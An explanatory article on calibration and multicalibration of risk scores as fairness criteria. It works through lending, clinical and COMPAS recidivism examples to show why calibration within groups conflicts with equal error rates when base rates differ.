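# Subgroup calibration and multicalibration as a test of fairness, and the maximum subgroup calibration error

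## What does it mean for a risk score to be calibrated within a group?

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that a statistical model assigns to a person as the probability that they will have some outcome. The score is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% go on to have it. Fairness researchers ask for the same match within particular groups, such as women or Black borrowers. Multicalibration requires it in every group in a large collection, where the groups may overlap. The maximum subgroup calibration error measures how far the score is from calibrated in the group where it does worst. Banks, hospitals and courts use risk scores, and a score that looks accurate for the whole population can be wrong for a group within it, whose members can lose money or miss out on medical care as a result.

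### Scores, outcomes and base rates

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will default. The lender cannot know, but can use the records of earlier borrowers to train a model that turns an applicant's data into a score. Such a model is a probabilistic classifier. The outcome, usually written Y, is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

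A score can be checked for calibration only against a defined outcome. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) linked about 300,000 credit records to demographic data and counted an account as bad if, roughly, it fell 90 or more days behind. Under its broad measure, 28% of people had at least one bad account, or a new collection or public record, within 18 months. Under its narrow measure, which followed newly opened accounts individually, 3.4% of accounts went bad. A score calibrated to the broad measure would overstate the narrow one about eightfold.

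### The condition, overall and inside a group

Calibration requires that, for every value v that the model gives out,

P(Y = 1 | score = v) = v.

The vertical bar means "among those with". Few people share exactly the same score, so an analyst sorts scores into bins and compares the scores in each bin with how often the outcome occurred. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of this sort that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, with 123 rain forecasts in ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% bin, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

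No single entry in Hallenbeck's table is right or wrong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, warn against reading a calibrated score as an individual's own probability, because the condition describes only the set of people who share the score. It also need not hold in any smaller set. Group calibration therefore adds the group to the condition: for every group a and every score v that occurs in it,

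P(Y = 1 | score = v, group = a) = v.

If this holds exactly, someone who already has the score learns nothing more about the outcome from learning the group. Every group's rate at score v is v, so the rate for everyone at that score is v too, and the two are equal:

P(Y = 1 | score = v, group = a) = P(Y = 1 | score = v).

This second equation is the sufficiency condition, which is slightly weaker than group calibration. Suppose that people with a score of 0.30 default at a rate of 40% in every group. The score then satisfies sufficiency but not calibration, and replacing 0.30 with 0.40 fixes it. Barocas and colleagues prove that such a relabelling always works when sufficiency holds, because the true rate at each score is then the same in all groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses the same pair of definitions. The serious failures occur when the true rate at the same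 score differs between groups, which no such relabelling can fix.

### One score, two groups

Suppose that 1,000 people receive a score of 0.30.

| | People with score 0.30 | Defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Group B | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

An auditor who looks only at the bottom row will pass this score, even though it overstates group A's risk by 5 percentage points and understates group B's by 20.

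Suppose a lender uses this score to set interest, lends each person $100, gets nothing back from defaulters, and wants only to break even. At a risk of 0.30, it must charge $42.86 in interest so that the 700 people who repay return the $100,000 it lent. Group A received $80,000 and returns $85,714, while group B received $20,000 and returns $14,286. Group A's borrowers therefore pay $5,714 more than their own defaults cost, which covers group B's shortfall. If each group were charged at its own rate, the interest would be about $33 per person in group A and $100 in group B. More generally, *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) describes the lower-risk group as carrying the costs of the higher-risk one.

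Many lenders also use a cut-off to approve or refuse loans. As Silva Filho and colleagues explain, the best cut-off for calibrated scores depends only on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. A lender that loses 2.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should refuse anyone with a risk above 1/3.5, or about 0.29. This lender turns away all 1,000 people. The 800 in group A had a real risk of 25% and should have received loans, which 600 of them would have repaid. If a default costs only twice what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off rises to 0.33 and everyone gets a loan. The lender then loses money on group B, and 100 people in that group end up with a default on their records.

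In a hospital, the same numbers can hurt the other group. Suppose the score predicts emergency admission, and a clinic offers nurse visits to every patient with a score of 0.40 or more. Patients with a 0.30 don't qualify, but half of those in group B are then admitted as emergencies without having had the visits that their real risk called for. An understated risk got group B cheap credit from the lender, but here it deprives them of care. Whether a group gains or loses from miscalibration therefore depends on what the decision-maker hands out as well as on the sign of the error.

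Miscalibration within a group does more harm when the person reading the scores also sees the group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that when two people from different groups have the same score, the decision-maker then has "a clear incentive to treat them differently". A loan officer who has watched enough group B borrowers default will learn to read their 0.30 as a 0.50, and will apply that reading to every member of the group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give this incentive, which economists call statistical discrimination, as one reason to care about calibration within groups. They measure the failure at a given score as the difference between the groups' outcome rates, which is 25 percentage points in the table above, and they treat a smaller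 gap as a smaller wrong.

### A real lender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found something close to the invented case when they audited an American online lending platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. They studied 79,251 personal loans that the platform funded in 2019, estimating borrowers' race and gender from their names. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform had not aimed for these gaps. It set higher profit targets for riskier borrowers, and its average targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest.

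Coots and colleagues attribute the result to miscalibration. A model that did not use race or gender underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, who correspond to group B in the table, and overestimated the risk of women. The platform withheld its own score, so the team trained this model on the same input data. The finding is therefore strong evidence about models trained on those inputs and somewhat weaker evidence about the platform's score.

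A calibration check compares the default rates of people with the same score. Comparing default rates among all approved borrowers can mislead, because approved borrowers in one group may be riskier than those in another. For example, a lender might estimate every risk perfectly and approve everyone under 10%. If the approved members of one group cluster near 9% and those of another near 2%, their default rates will differ widely even though every score is right.

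### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A calibrated score can be useless. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 50% each morning. Another has a crystal ball, announces 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated. Dawid calls calibration a minimal "sanity check" that discredits forecasters who fail it but proves little about those who pass.

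The Brier score is the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes, so lower is better. It distinguishes the two forecasters, who get 0.25 and 0. *Calibeating* (2022) describes the standard way to split it into a calibration part and a refinement part, which is small when the forecasts separate occasions with different outcomes. In the table of 1,000 people, giving everyone the base rate of 0.30 yields a Brier score of 0.21. Giving group A 0.25 and group B 0.50 corrects the group calibration but lowers the Brier score only to 0.20, because nearly all of the uncertainty about who will default remains. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) uses this rule, which gives every member the group average, as its example of a pathological score that satisfies both calibration and sufficiency.

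A model can also rank people well without being calibrated. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Halving every score in a calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged but destroys the calibration. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) describes a real example, an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin. The students it placed in the high-risk category graduated least often, but the predicted graduation rates did not match the real ones.

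American credit scores show the same split. The Federal Reserve found that higher scores went with fewer serious delinquencies inside every demographic group it examined. But on average, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than other people with similar scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants fell behind less often. How much this matters is open to dispute. Barocas and colleagues plotted the study's published statistics by race, judged the curves "reasonably well aligned", and concluded that a rescaled score would be roughly calibrated in each group. Judging a plot by eye is subjective, which is one reason to measure the gap with a single number.

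### From rain to test bias to algorithms

Meteorologists studied calibration long before it was applied to fairness. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained about half the time, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, much as machine-learning engineers now correct the scores of trained models. Brier also recognized the limits of this check, since a forecaster with no skill should state the long-run frequency of rain every day, while the most useful forecasts are those near 0% or 100%. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), later defined a well-calibrated forecaster with an example that textbooks still repeat, in which 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur in the long run.

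This idea was applied to fairness in educational testing in the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966; journal version 1968) asked whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students. She called a test biased against or in favour of a subgroup if predictions from the common regression line were "consistently too high or too low" for its members. At two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At a third, in the southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Her criterion is sufficiency restricted to straight-line predictions, so knowing a student's group should not improve a straight-line prediction of the outcome from the score.

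According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), other psychologists objected in the 1970s that Cleary's criterion ignored differences in error rates, rival definitions multiplied, and the search for a fairness formula nearly stopped after 1976. Machine-learning researchers resumed it in about 2011. Calibration became central to their debate in 2016, when journalists reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, made different errors for Black and white defendants, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated for both.

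The usual argument for calibration within groups is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of white and Black defendants who, with the same risk score of 7, reoffend at comparable rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to this view at length, partly on the premise that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group. Suppose the 200 people in group B get their correct score of 0.50, but those with steady jobs default at 30% and the others at 70%. The new score means the same thing for A and B but different things for the employed and the unemployed. So "same meaning" is always relative to a list of groups that somebody chose. This weakens the argument considerably, though the lender's and the clinic's mistakes are just as real, and it raises the question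 of which groups belong on the list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes including every sufficiently large group that a computation of limited complexity can pick out from the data.

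## What does multicalibration require for overlapping and intersectional groups?

The shortest list of groups divides people by one attribute at a time, into women, men, each race and each age band. A score can be right on average for every group on such a list and still be wrong for every person. Suppose a lender gives a score of 0.30 to 1,000 applicants, 250 from each combination of two races and two sexes. Within each combination, everyone has the same true risk of default.

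| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Race B | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a score predicts a 30% default risk for each of 1,000 people. The actual default rate is 30% in both races and both sexes, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds no error. But the score is off by 10 percentage points in every intersectional subgroup, meaning a group defined by several attributes together. A lender that refuses anyone with a score above 0.29 turns away all 1,000 people, including 500 whose real risk was 20%.

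In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave an example of the same pattern in yes-or-no decisions. Their hypothetical classifier accepts only Black men and white women, so it accepts half of each race and half of each sex but rejects every Black woman. They also found similar violations in real data after applying standard learning methods.

This can happen unintentionally. A linear regression that uses race and sex, but has no term for their combination, gives exactly the score in the table, because the best additive fit to those four rates is a flat 0.30. More flexible models can have the same problem. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated outcomes that depended on gender, ethnicity and the two together. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was often more accurate overall than a linear model but could still show more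 bias within groups. A simulation is little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, but this one shows that low overall error doesn't guarantee low bias within groups.

### The definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues fix in advance a collection C of groups and a tolerance α between 0 and 1. The groups may overlap, so a Black woman of 62 can belong to "women", "Black women" and "people over 60" at once. A score is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

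A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if we can set aside at most a fraction α of the group's members so that, for every score v, the true probabilities of the remaining members with that score average within α of v. Setting members aside allows for scores that only a handful of members receive.

The score in the table is perfectly calibrated on the collection C = {race A, race B, women, men}. If C also contains the four intersections, the score is α-multicalibrated only if α is at least 0.10.

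The tolerance applies to the people in S who share a score, however few they are compared with the whole population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this because, if errors were measured relative to the population, a model could spread them over many scores, each with a few people, and every error would look negligible. They also compare scores with true probabilities, which nobody can observe, but they show that in a large enough group, a score that is α-calibrated against the true probabilities will very likely be 2α-calibrated against the recorded outcomes.

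### Why C cannot contain every group

If C contained every possible group, some groups would contain one person, and calibration would require that person's score to equal their true probability. Derr and colleagues point out that only the Bayes optimal predictor, which assigns everyone their true probability given the data, is trustworthy for all individuals. An auditor who defined groups using recorded outcomes could demand even more. Everyone who scored 0.30 and then defaulted would form a group with a 100% default rate, so their score would have to be 1. Kearns and colleagues similarly point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified.

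Once outcomes are known, an auditor may find a group that did better than its scores predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the learning algorithm may have missed a pattern in the data, or the group's members may have been lucky. They therefore require calibration only for groups that are computationally identifiable, meaning that a simple enough computation could have picked them out beforehand. A group defined by a combination of four attributes qualifies, and so does one defined by a small decision tree. A random subset of the population does not, because the only way to describe it is to list its members. Each group must also make up at least some fraction γ of the population.

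These groups need not involve race, sex or any other protected attribute. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender that focuses on richer applicants and gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. That score may be right on average for the community, but it excludes members who would repay. If a short rule on the data identifies those members, multicalibration requires the lender to score them accurately. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls the lender's shortcut algorithmic stereotyping.

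Limiting C in this way also keeps the requirement achievable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that there is always an α-multicalibrated score whose complexity does not depend on that of the true probabilities. If a circuit of size s can compute membership in each group, a circuit of size proportional to s/(α⁴γ) can compute the score. They describe this as only slightly larger, which seems generous, since 1/(α⁴γ) is 100,000 when α and γ are both 0.10. This is an upper bound, though, and a practical score may be much simpler.

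### The same condition as a set of tests

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues restate the definition in a form that is easier to calculate with, and Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use it to define a multicalibration error:

sup over c in C and w in W of |E[c(X) · w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]|

Here X is a person's data, f(X) is the score and Y is the outcome, so Y − f(X) is the prediction error for one person. The function c(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The weight w depends only on the score, and might be 1 for scores between 0.25 and 0.35 and 0 otherwise. E averages the product over the population, and "sup" takes the largest average over all allowed pairs of c and w. A small value means that scores are not consistently too high or too low for any group in C, at any level of score.

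In the four-cell example everyone has the same score, so w can be 1. If c picks out women, those of race A contribute ¼ × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.025 and those of race B contribute +0.025, for a total of zero. If c picks out only the women of race A, the result is 0.025 in absolute value. That is a quarter of the group's error, because the average is over the whole population and the group is a quarter of it. A group with 1% of the population therefore cannot contribute more than 0.01, however bad its scores are.

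The true probability of the outcome for someone with data x, f*(x), passes every one of these tests. Among people who share the same x, c(x) and w(f*(x)) are fixed numbers, and Y − f*(x) averages zero by the definition of f*. The product therefore averages zero for every x, and so over the whole population, whichever groups C contains. Adding groups never makes the requirements contradict one another, because f* always meets them all. The proof assumes that X determines group membership. The lending model of Coots and colleagues did not use race, so even the best possible probabilities given its inputs could have been miscalibrated for Black borrowers.

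### Multiaccuracy and low-degree multicalibration

Multiaccuracy uses the same groups but drops the condition on score levels. It uses only the weight w = 1, so the average score in each group must be close to the group's base rate. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) developed a correction method based on it and applied it to tasks including recognising gender from photographs. An earlier audit of commercial gender-recognition systems had found accuracy gaps of up to 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

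Multiaccuracy can miss large errors in risk scores. For example, the 250 women of race A have a true risk of 20%. A model could give a score of 0 to the 125 whose phone numbers end in an odd digit and 0.40 to the other 125. The average score would be 0.20, so multiaccuracy would hold for the group, but the lender with the 0.29 cut-off would turn away half of these women because of a digit in their phone numbers.

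Gopalan, Kim and colleagues define a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration, partly because the weaker ones need less data. Degree-k multicalibration uses the weights 1, f, f², …, fᵏ⁻¹, so degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds the requirement that E[c(X) · f(X) · (Y − f(X))] be close to zero. The phone-number score fails this requirement. Women with a score of 0 contribute nothing, those with 0.40 contribute 0.40 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.08, and the average within the group is −0.04.

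The general reason takes one line of algebra. If degree 2 holds exactly, then within each group E[f · f*] = E[f²], and so

E[(f* − f)²] = E[f*²] − 2E[f · f*] + E[f²] = E[f*²] − E[f²].

The left side is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so E[f²] is at most E[f*²]. Since degree 1 also makes the averages of f and f* equal, scores cannot vary more within a group than the true risks do. If everyone in the group has the same risk, they must all get the same score.

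Degree 2 can still miss errors within a group. Suppose equal numbers of people in a group receive scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and their outcome rates are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55. The errors of +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05 cancel, both on their own and when each is multiplied by its score. The group passes even though people who score 0.30 have a risk of only 0.20. Degree 3 detects these errors. Full multicalibration tests each narrow band of scores separately, so errors in one band cannot offset errors in another.

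A randomised model can also be perfectly calibrated overall while giving identical people different scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives the example of a population split equally between people who never have the outcome and people who always do. The model gives each person a score of either 1/3 or 2/3. Those who never have the outcome get 1/3 two times out of three, and those who always have it get 2/3 two times out of three. The inconsistency shows up as miscalibration only if C contains one of the two halves as a group. Until 2026, the methods that needed the least data for multicalibration all produced randomised scores, and Noarov and Roth proved that methods producing fixed scores can do equally well.

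### One score for many decisions

Multicalibration also has a benefit unrelated to fairness. A loss function assigns a penalty to each action under each outcome. The two lenders in the previous section had different loss functions and hence different cut-offs. Engineers normally choose a loss before training, and the resulting model may work badly for other decisions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model for an infectious disease, which could be used to decide whether someone may go for a stroll or work in a nursing home. Errors in these two decisions have very different consequences. The paper also shows that recalibrating a model built for one loss may not make it suitable for another, because the best linear classifier for each can weight the inputs differently.

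An omnipredictor is a single score that works for a whole family of losses. For each loss, a simple rule, such as a cut-off, turns the score into an action. The rule's expected loss must be almost as low as that of the best hypothesis for that loss in a comparison class C. The main theorem of *Omnipredictors* is that a score that is multicalibrated on C does this for every convex loss that meets mild smoothness conditions. The class C can contain real-valued functions as well as yes-or-no groups.

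The proof considers people with the same score. Multicalibration means that no function in C correlates with the outcome among them, so a hypothesis gains nothing by varying its action from one of them to another. Under a convex loss, where the loss of a middle action is never more than the average loss of two extremes, a single action for all of them does at least as well, and the best single action depends only on the score. The theorem can fail if the loss is not convex or if the comparison class includes yes-or-no rules that apply cut-offs to the functions in C. If C contains every combination of a subgroup with a hypothesis, the score can also be used with a different loss for each subgroup, which is useful when a treatment affects old and young patients differently.

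Some of these uses don't require full multicalibration. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) proposes calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines calibration over the whole population with multiaccuracy in the groups. This combination gives a stronger guarantee than omniprediction for a narrower family of losses, and it is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy.

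The theorem does not work in reverse. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026) that an omnipredictor need not even match the overall base rate. Suppose half the population has the outcome, in a pattern that nothing in C can detect. A score of 0.50 for everyone then does about as well as anything in C. Raising the score to 1 for exactly those who have the outcome makes no loss worse, because every change moves a score toward the truth. But the average score is now 0.75, while the base rate is 0.50. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a score advertised as good for many decisions is calibrated for any group.

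### Who chooses the groups

With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ full intersections, so ten attributes produce 1,024. If groups can also leave some attributes unspecified, so that "women over 60" counts as well as "Black women over 60", the number rises to 3ⁿ, or 59,049. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which produce 2,592 intersections even without age. A sample of 100,000 people would average fewer than 39 per intersection.

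Calibration does not determine which attributes should define the groups, so someone has to choose them. Derr and colleagues observe that the choice of groups is independent of the choice of calibration notion. Kearns and colleagues build their groups from protected attributes only. They cite Facebook's hate-speech policy as reported in 2017, which protected any combination of traits such as race, sex and religious affiliation, and so protected Black women as a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any attribute in the data, so borrowers with steady jobs can form a group. If only protected attributes defined the groups, these borrowers would not be one, and a lender could keep overstating their risk.

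How much a small group should count is also partly a moral question. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population, because nobody can reliably estimate the disparity in a tiny group. The test form of multicalibration includes the same weighting. Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weighting gives the least protection to small groups, whose members are often already disadvantaged and underrepresented in the data. A group one-tenth the size of another can suffer a disparity ten times as large and still pass. They also object that the weighting discourages collecting more data on a small group, because doing so can make the same model look worse. If a model is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%.

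They propose setting one standard for all groups and being explicit about uncertainty. An "optimist" calls a model fair unless the data show that some group falls below the standard, while a "pessimist" calls it unfair until the data show that every group meets it. This is more honest than shrinking the error, but with only a few people per group, the optimist will still pass almost any model and the pessimist almost none.

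When C is very large, no auditor can check its groups one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated score is, in the worst case, as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels somewhat better than chance. In practice, engineers train an ordinary model to predict the original model's errors, then correct the scores of the groups it finds. This second model determines which groups are protected. For example, a decision tree of depth two can find Black women but not Black women over 60.

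Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, is sceptical of theorists who told her that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could simply use a multicalibrated model. She notes that some researchers in medical risk prediction consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no explicit list of protected groups and that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. This is good evidence that multicalibration is now practical for a company with as much data as Meta, but a hospital with far fewer records may still have to settle for a short list of groups chosen by hand.

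## Why can a score calibrated in every group not also have equal error rates?

Calibration compares people who have the same score. A defendant who is rated dangerous but never reoffends has reason to ask instead how often the score makes that mistake in other groups. The journalists who criticised the COMPAS risk score in 2016 compared these error rates, while its defenders compared people whom the tool had rated alike. Both sides were right about the numbers, and within months several researchers had proved that a useful score can almost never pass both tests when groups have different base rates.

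### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool developed by the company Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* argued that the tool was wrong about as often for Black defendants as for white ones, but in different ways.

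ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains how its reporters reached this result. They obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend.

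| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those who did not reoffend) | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those who reoffended) | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value (share who reoffended among those flagged) | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

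ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Northpointe replied in a July 2016 technical report that relied on the positive predictive value (PPV), which was similar for both races. Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also objected in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics and used regression to check that COMPAS was calibrated.

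The two sides disagreed much less about the data than about which row of the table mattered. ProPublica's own analysis had found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both races. Some critics thought a cut-off of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were still three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

### The proof for scores

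Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conflict does not depend on how Northpointe built its tool. They considered three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated within each group. The second, balance for the negative class, requires people without the outcome to have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the positive class, requires the same for people with the outcome.

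Take a calibrated group with base rate p. Among its members with score v, a share v has the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. Adding up over every value of v, the group's average score must equal p. Now let x be the average score of members without the outcome, who make up 1 − p of the group, and let y be the average score of members with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

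If y is less than 1, dividing gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, which makes the left side the same, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. When the base rates differ, calibration and balance can therefore both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else.

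For example, suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.60 in both. Calibration then requires people without the outcome to have an average score of 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. If the base rates are equal, there is no conflict, since giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it also covers a judge's private estimates of risk.

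The impossibility result assumes a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample for outcomes on a scale. Suppose the outcome is the share of a loan that a borrower fails to repay, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender can tell only whether it will be above or below one half. The lender predicts 0.75 for borrowers above one half and 0.25 for those below. Suppose also that one group makes up 90% of the borrowers above one half and 10% of those below, and that group membership is unrelated to the outcome within each half. Each prediction is then right on average in both groups, and borrowers with the same outcome always get the same prediction, even though the groups have very different average losses.

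### The proof for flags

Northpointe had defended the flags and not the scores themselves, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a matching result for them. In any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. A share p(1 − FNR) of the group has the outcome and is flagged. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the share of the group that is falsely flagged by the share without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the identity's formula for FPR.

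If a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, its false positive rate in each group depends on the base rate. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them and 233 of the 500 who don't, so its false positive rate is 0.47. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, and the score flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who don't, so its false positive rate is 0.20. People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

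Equalised odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Chouldechova's identity rules out combining equalised odds with equal PPVs, unless the base rates are equal or the flags make no mistakes. She writes that developers can give up equality in false negative rates, false positive rates or PPVs.

If COMPAS kept the PPV for Black defendants at the white figure of 59% and also matched the white false positive rate, its false negative rate for Black defendants would rise to about 70%. It would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be a better choice than unequal false negative rates, at least in some cases, and notes that a court could accept unequal PPVs by using different cut-offs for the two groups.

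### Equal PPV is not calibration

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes Northpointe's reply as an appeal to calibration, but Chouldechova treats equal positive predictive value (PPV) as a condition separate from calibration. PPV is measured over everyone above the cut-off together, while calibration is measured at each score.

Like the default rates of approved borrowers, PPVs can therefore differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated. Equal PPVs can also hide miscalibration. Suppose half of the flagged people in one group score 0.60 and half score 0.90, but both halves reoffend at a rate of 75%. The PPV is 0.75, the same as if the scores were calibrated, but the scores of 0.60 are too low and the scores of 0.90 are too high.

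In the COMPAS data, white defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so flagged Black defendants probably had higher scores on average than flagged white defendants. Even a perfectly calibrated score would then have a somewhat higher PPV for Black defendants, which is what ProPublica found. ProPublica also found that Black defendants reoffended more often within each risk category. The score could have slightly understated their risk, but each category pools several scores, so the difference could also arise because Black defendants had higher average scores within each category.

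### A calibrated score with a separate decision rule

Calibration allows PPVs to differ between groups, so a calibrated score can produce flags with equal error rates at a particular cut-off. In the following example, the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and each group has only two distinct scores.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| People with the higher score | 450, of whom 350 have the outcome | 350, of whom 210 have the outcome |
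| Lower score | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| People with the lower score | 550, of whom 150 have the outcome | 650, of whom 90 have the outcome |
| False positive rate at a cut-off of 0.50 | 20% (100 of 500) | 20% (140 of 700) |
| False negative rate at a cut-off of 0.50 | 30% (150 of 500) | 30% (90 of 300) |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, apart from rounding, and the flags satisfy equalised odds. This is consistent with Kleinberg's theorem, because people without the outcome have an average score of 0.37 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. A decision-maker who acts only on the flag never uses these averages.

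*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when a calibrated score can produce equal error rates in two groups once a cut-off is applied. In each group, the outcome rate must be at or above the cut-off among flagged people and below it among everyone else. The data must also be informative enough to reach the same pair of error rates in both groups. The paper's algorithm estimates the most accurate score, finds the best error rates that meet these conditions, and then builds the most accurate calibrated score that produces them. On the COMPAS data, it removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a lending example, it led to higher profits and more loans to creditworthy applicants than the common practice of dropping sensitive attributes.

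This avoids the conflict, but only for a limited range of cut-offs, which for the score in the table is 0.27 to 0.60. A judge who set the cut-off at 0.65 would flag 450 people in the first group and nobody in the second. The designer therefore has to know the cut-off in advance, so the score loses much of the advantage of working for many decisions. The scores may also have to be less accurate than the data allow, and the person reading them cannot tell whether they are.

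Another approach leaves the score alone and adjusts the decision. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, start from the expected loss of each possible decision for a person, raise or lower it based on the groups the person probably belongs to, and choose the decision with the lowest result. For equalised odds, each group combines an attribute and an outcome, such as women who will repay. The outcome isn't known in advance, so a model has to predict membership. Xian and Zhao prove that the remaining unfairness is at most that model's multicalibration error, plus the error from estimating the adjustments on a finite sample. Multicalibration is therefore useful here even to someone who cares only about error rates. The method lowers accuracy, which tends to fall faster as the permitted gap in error rates approaches zero.

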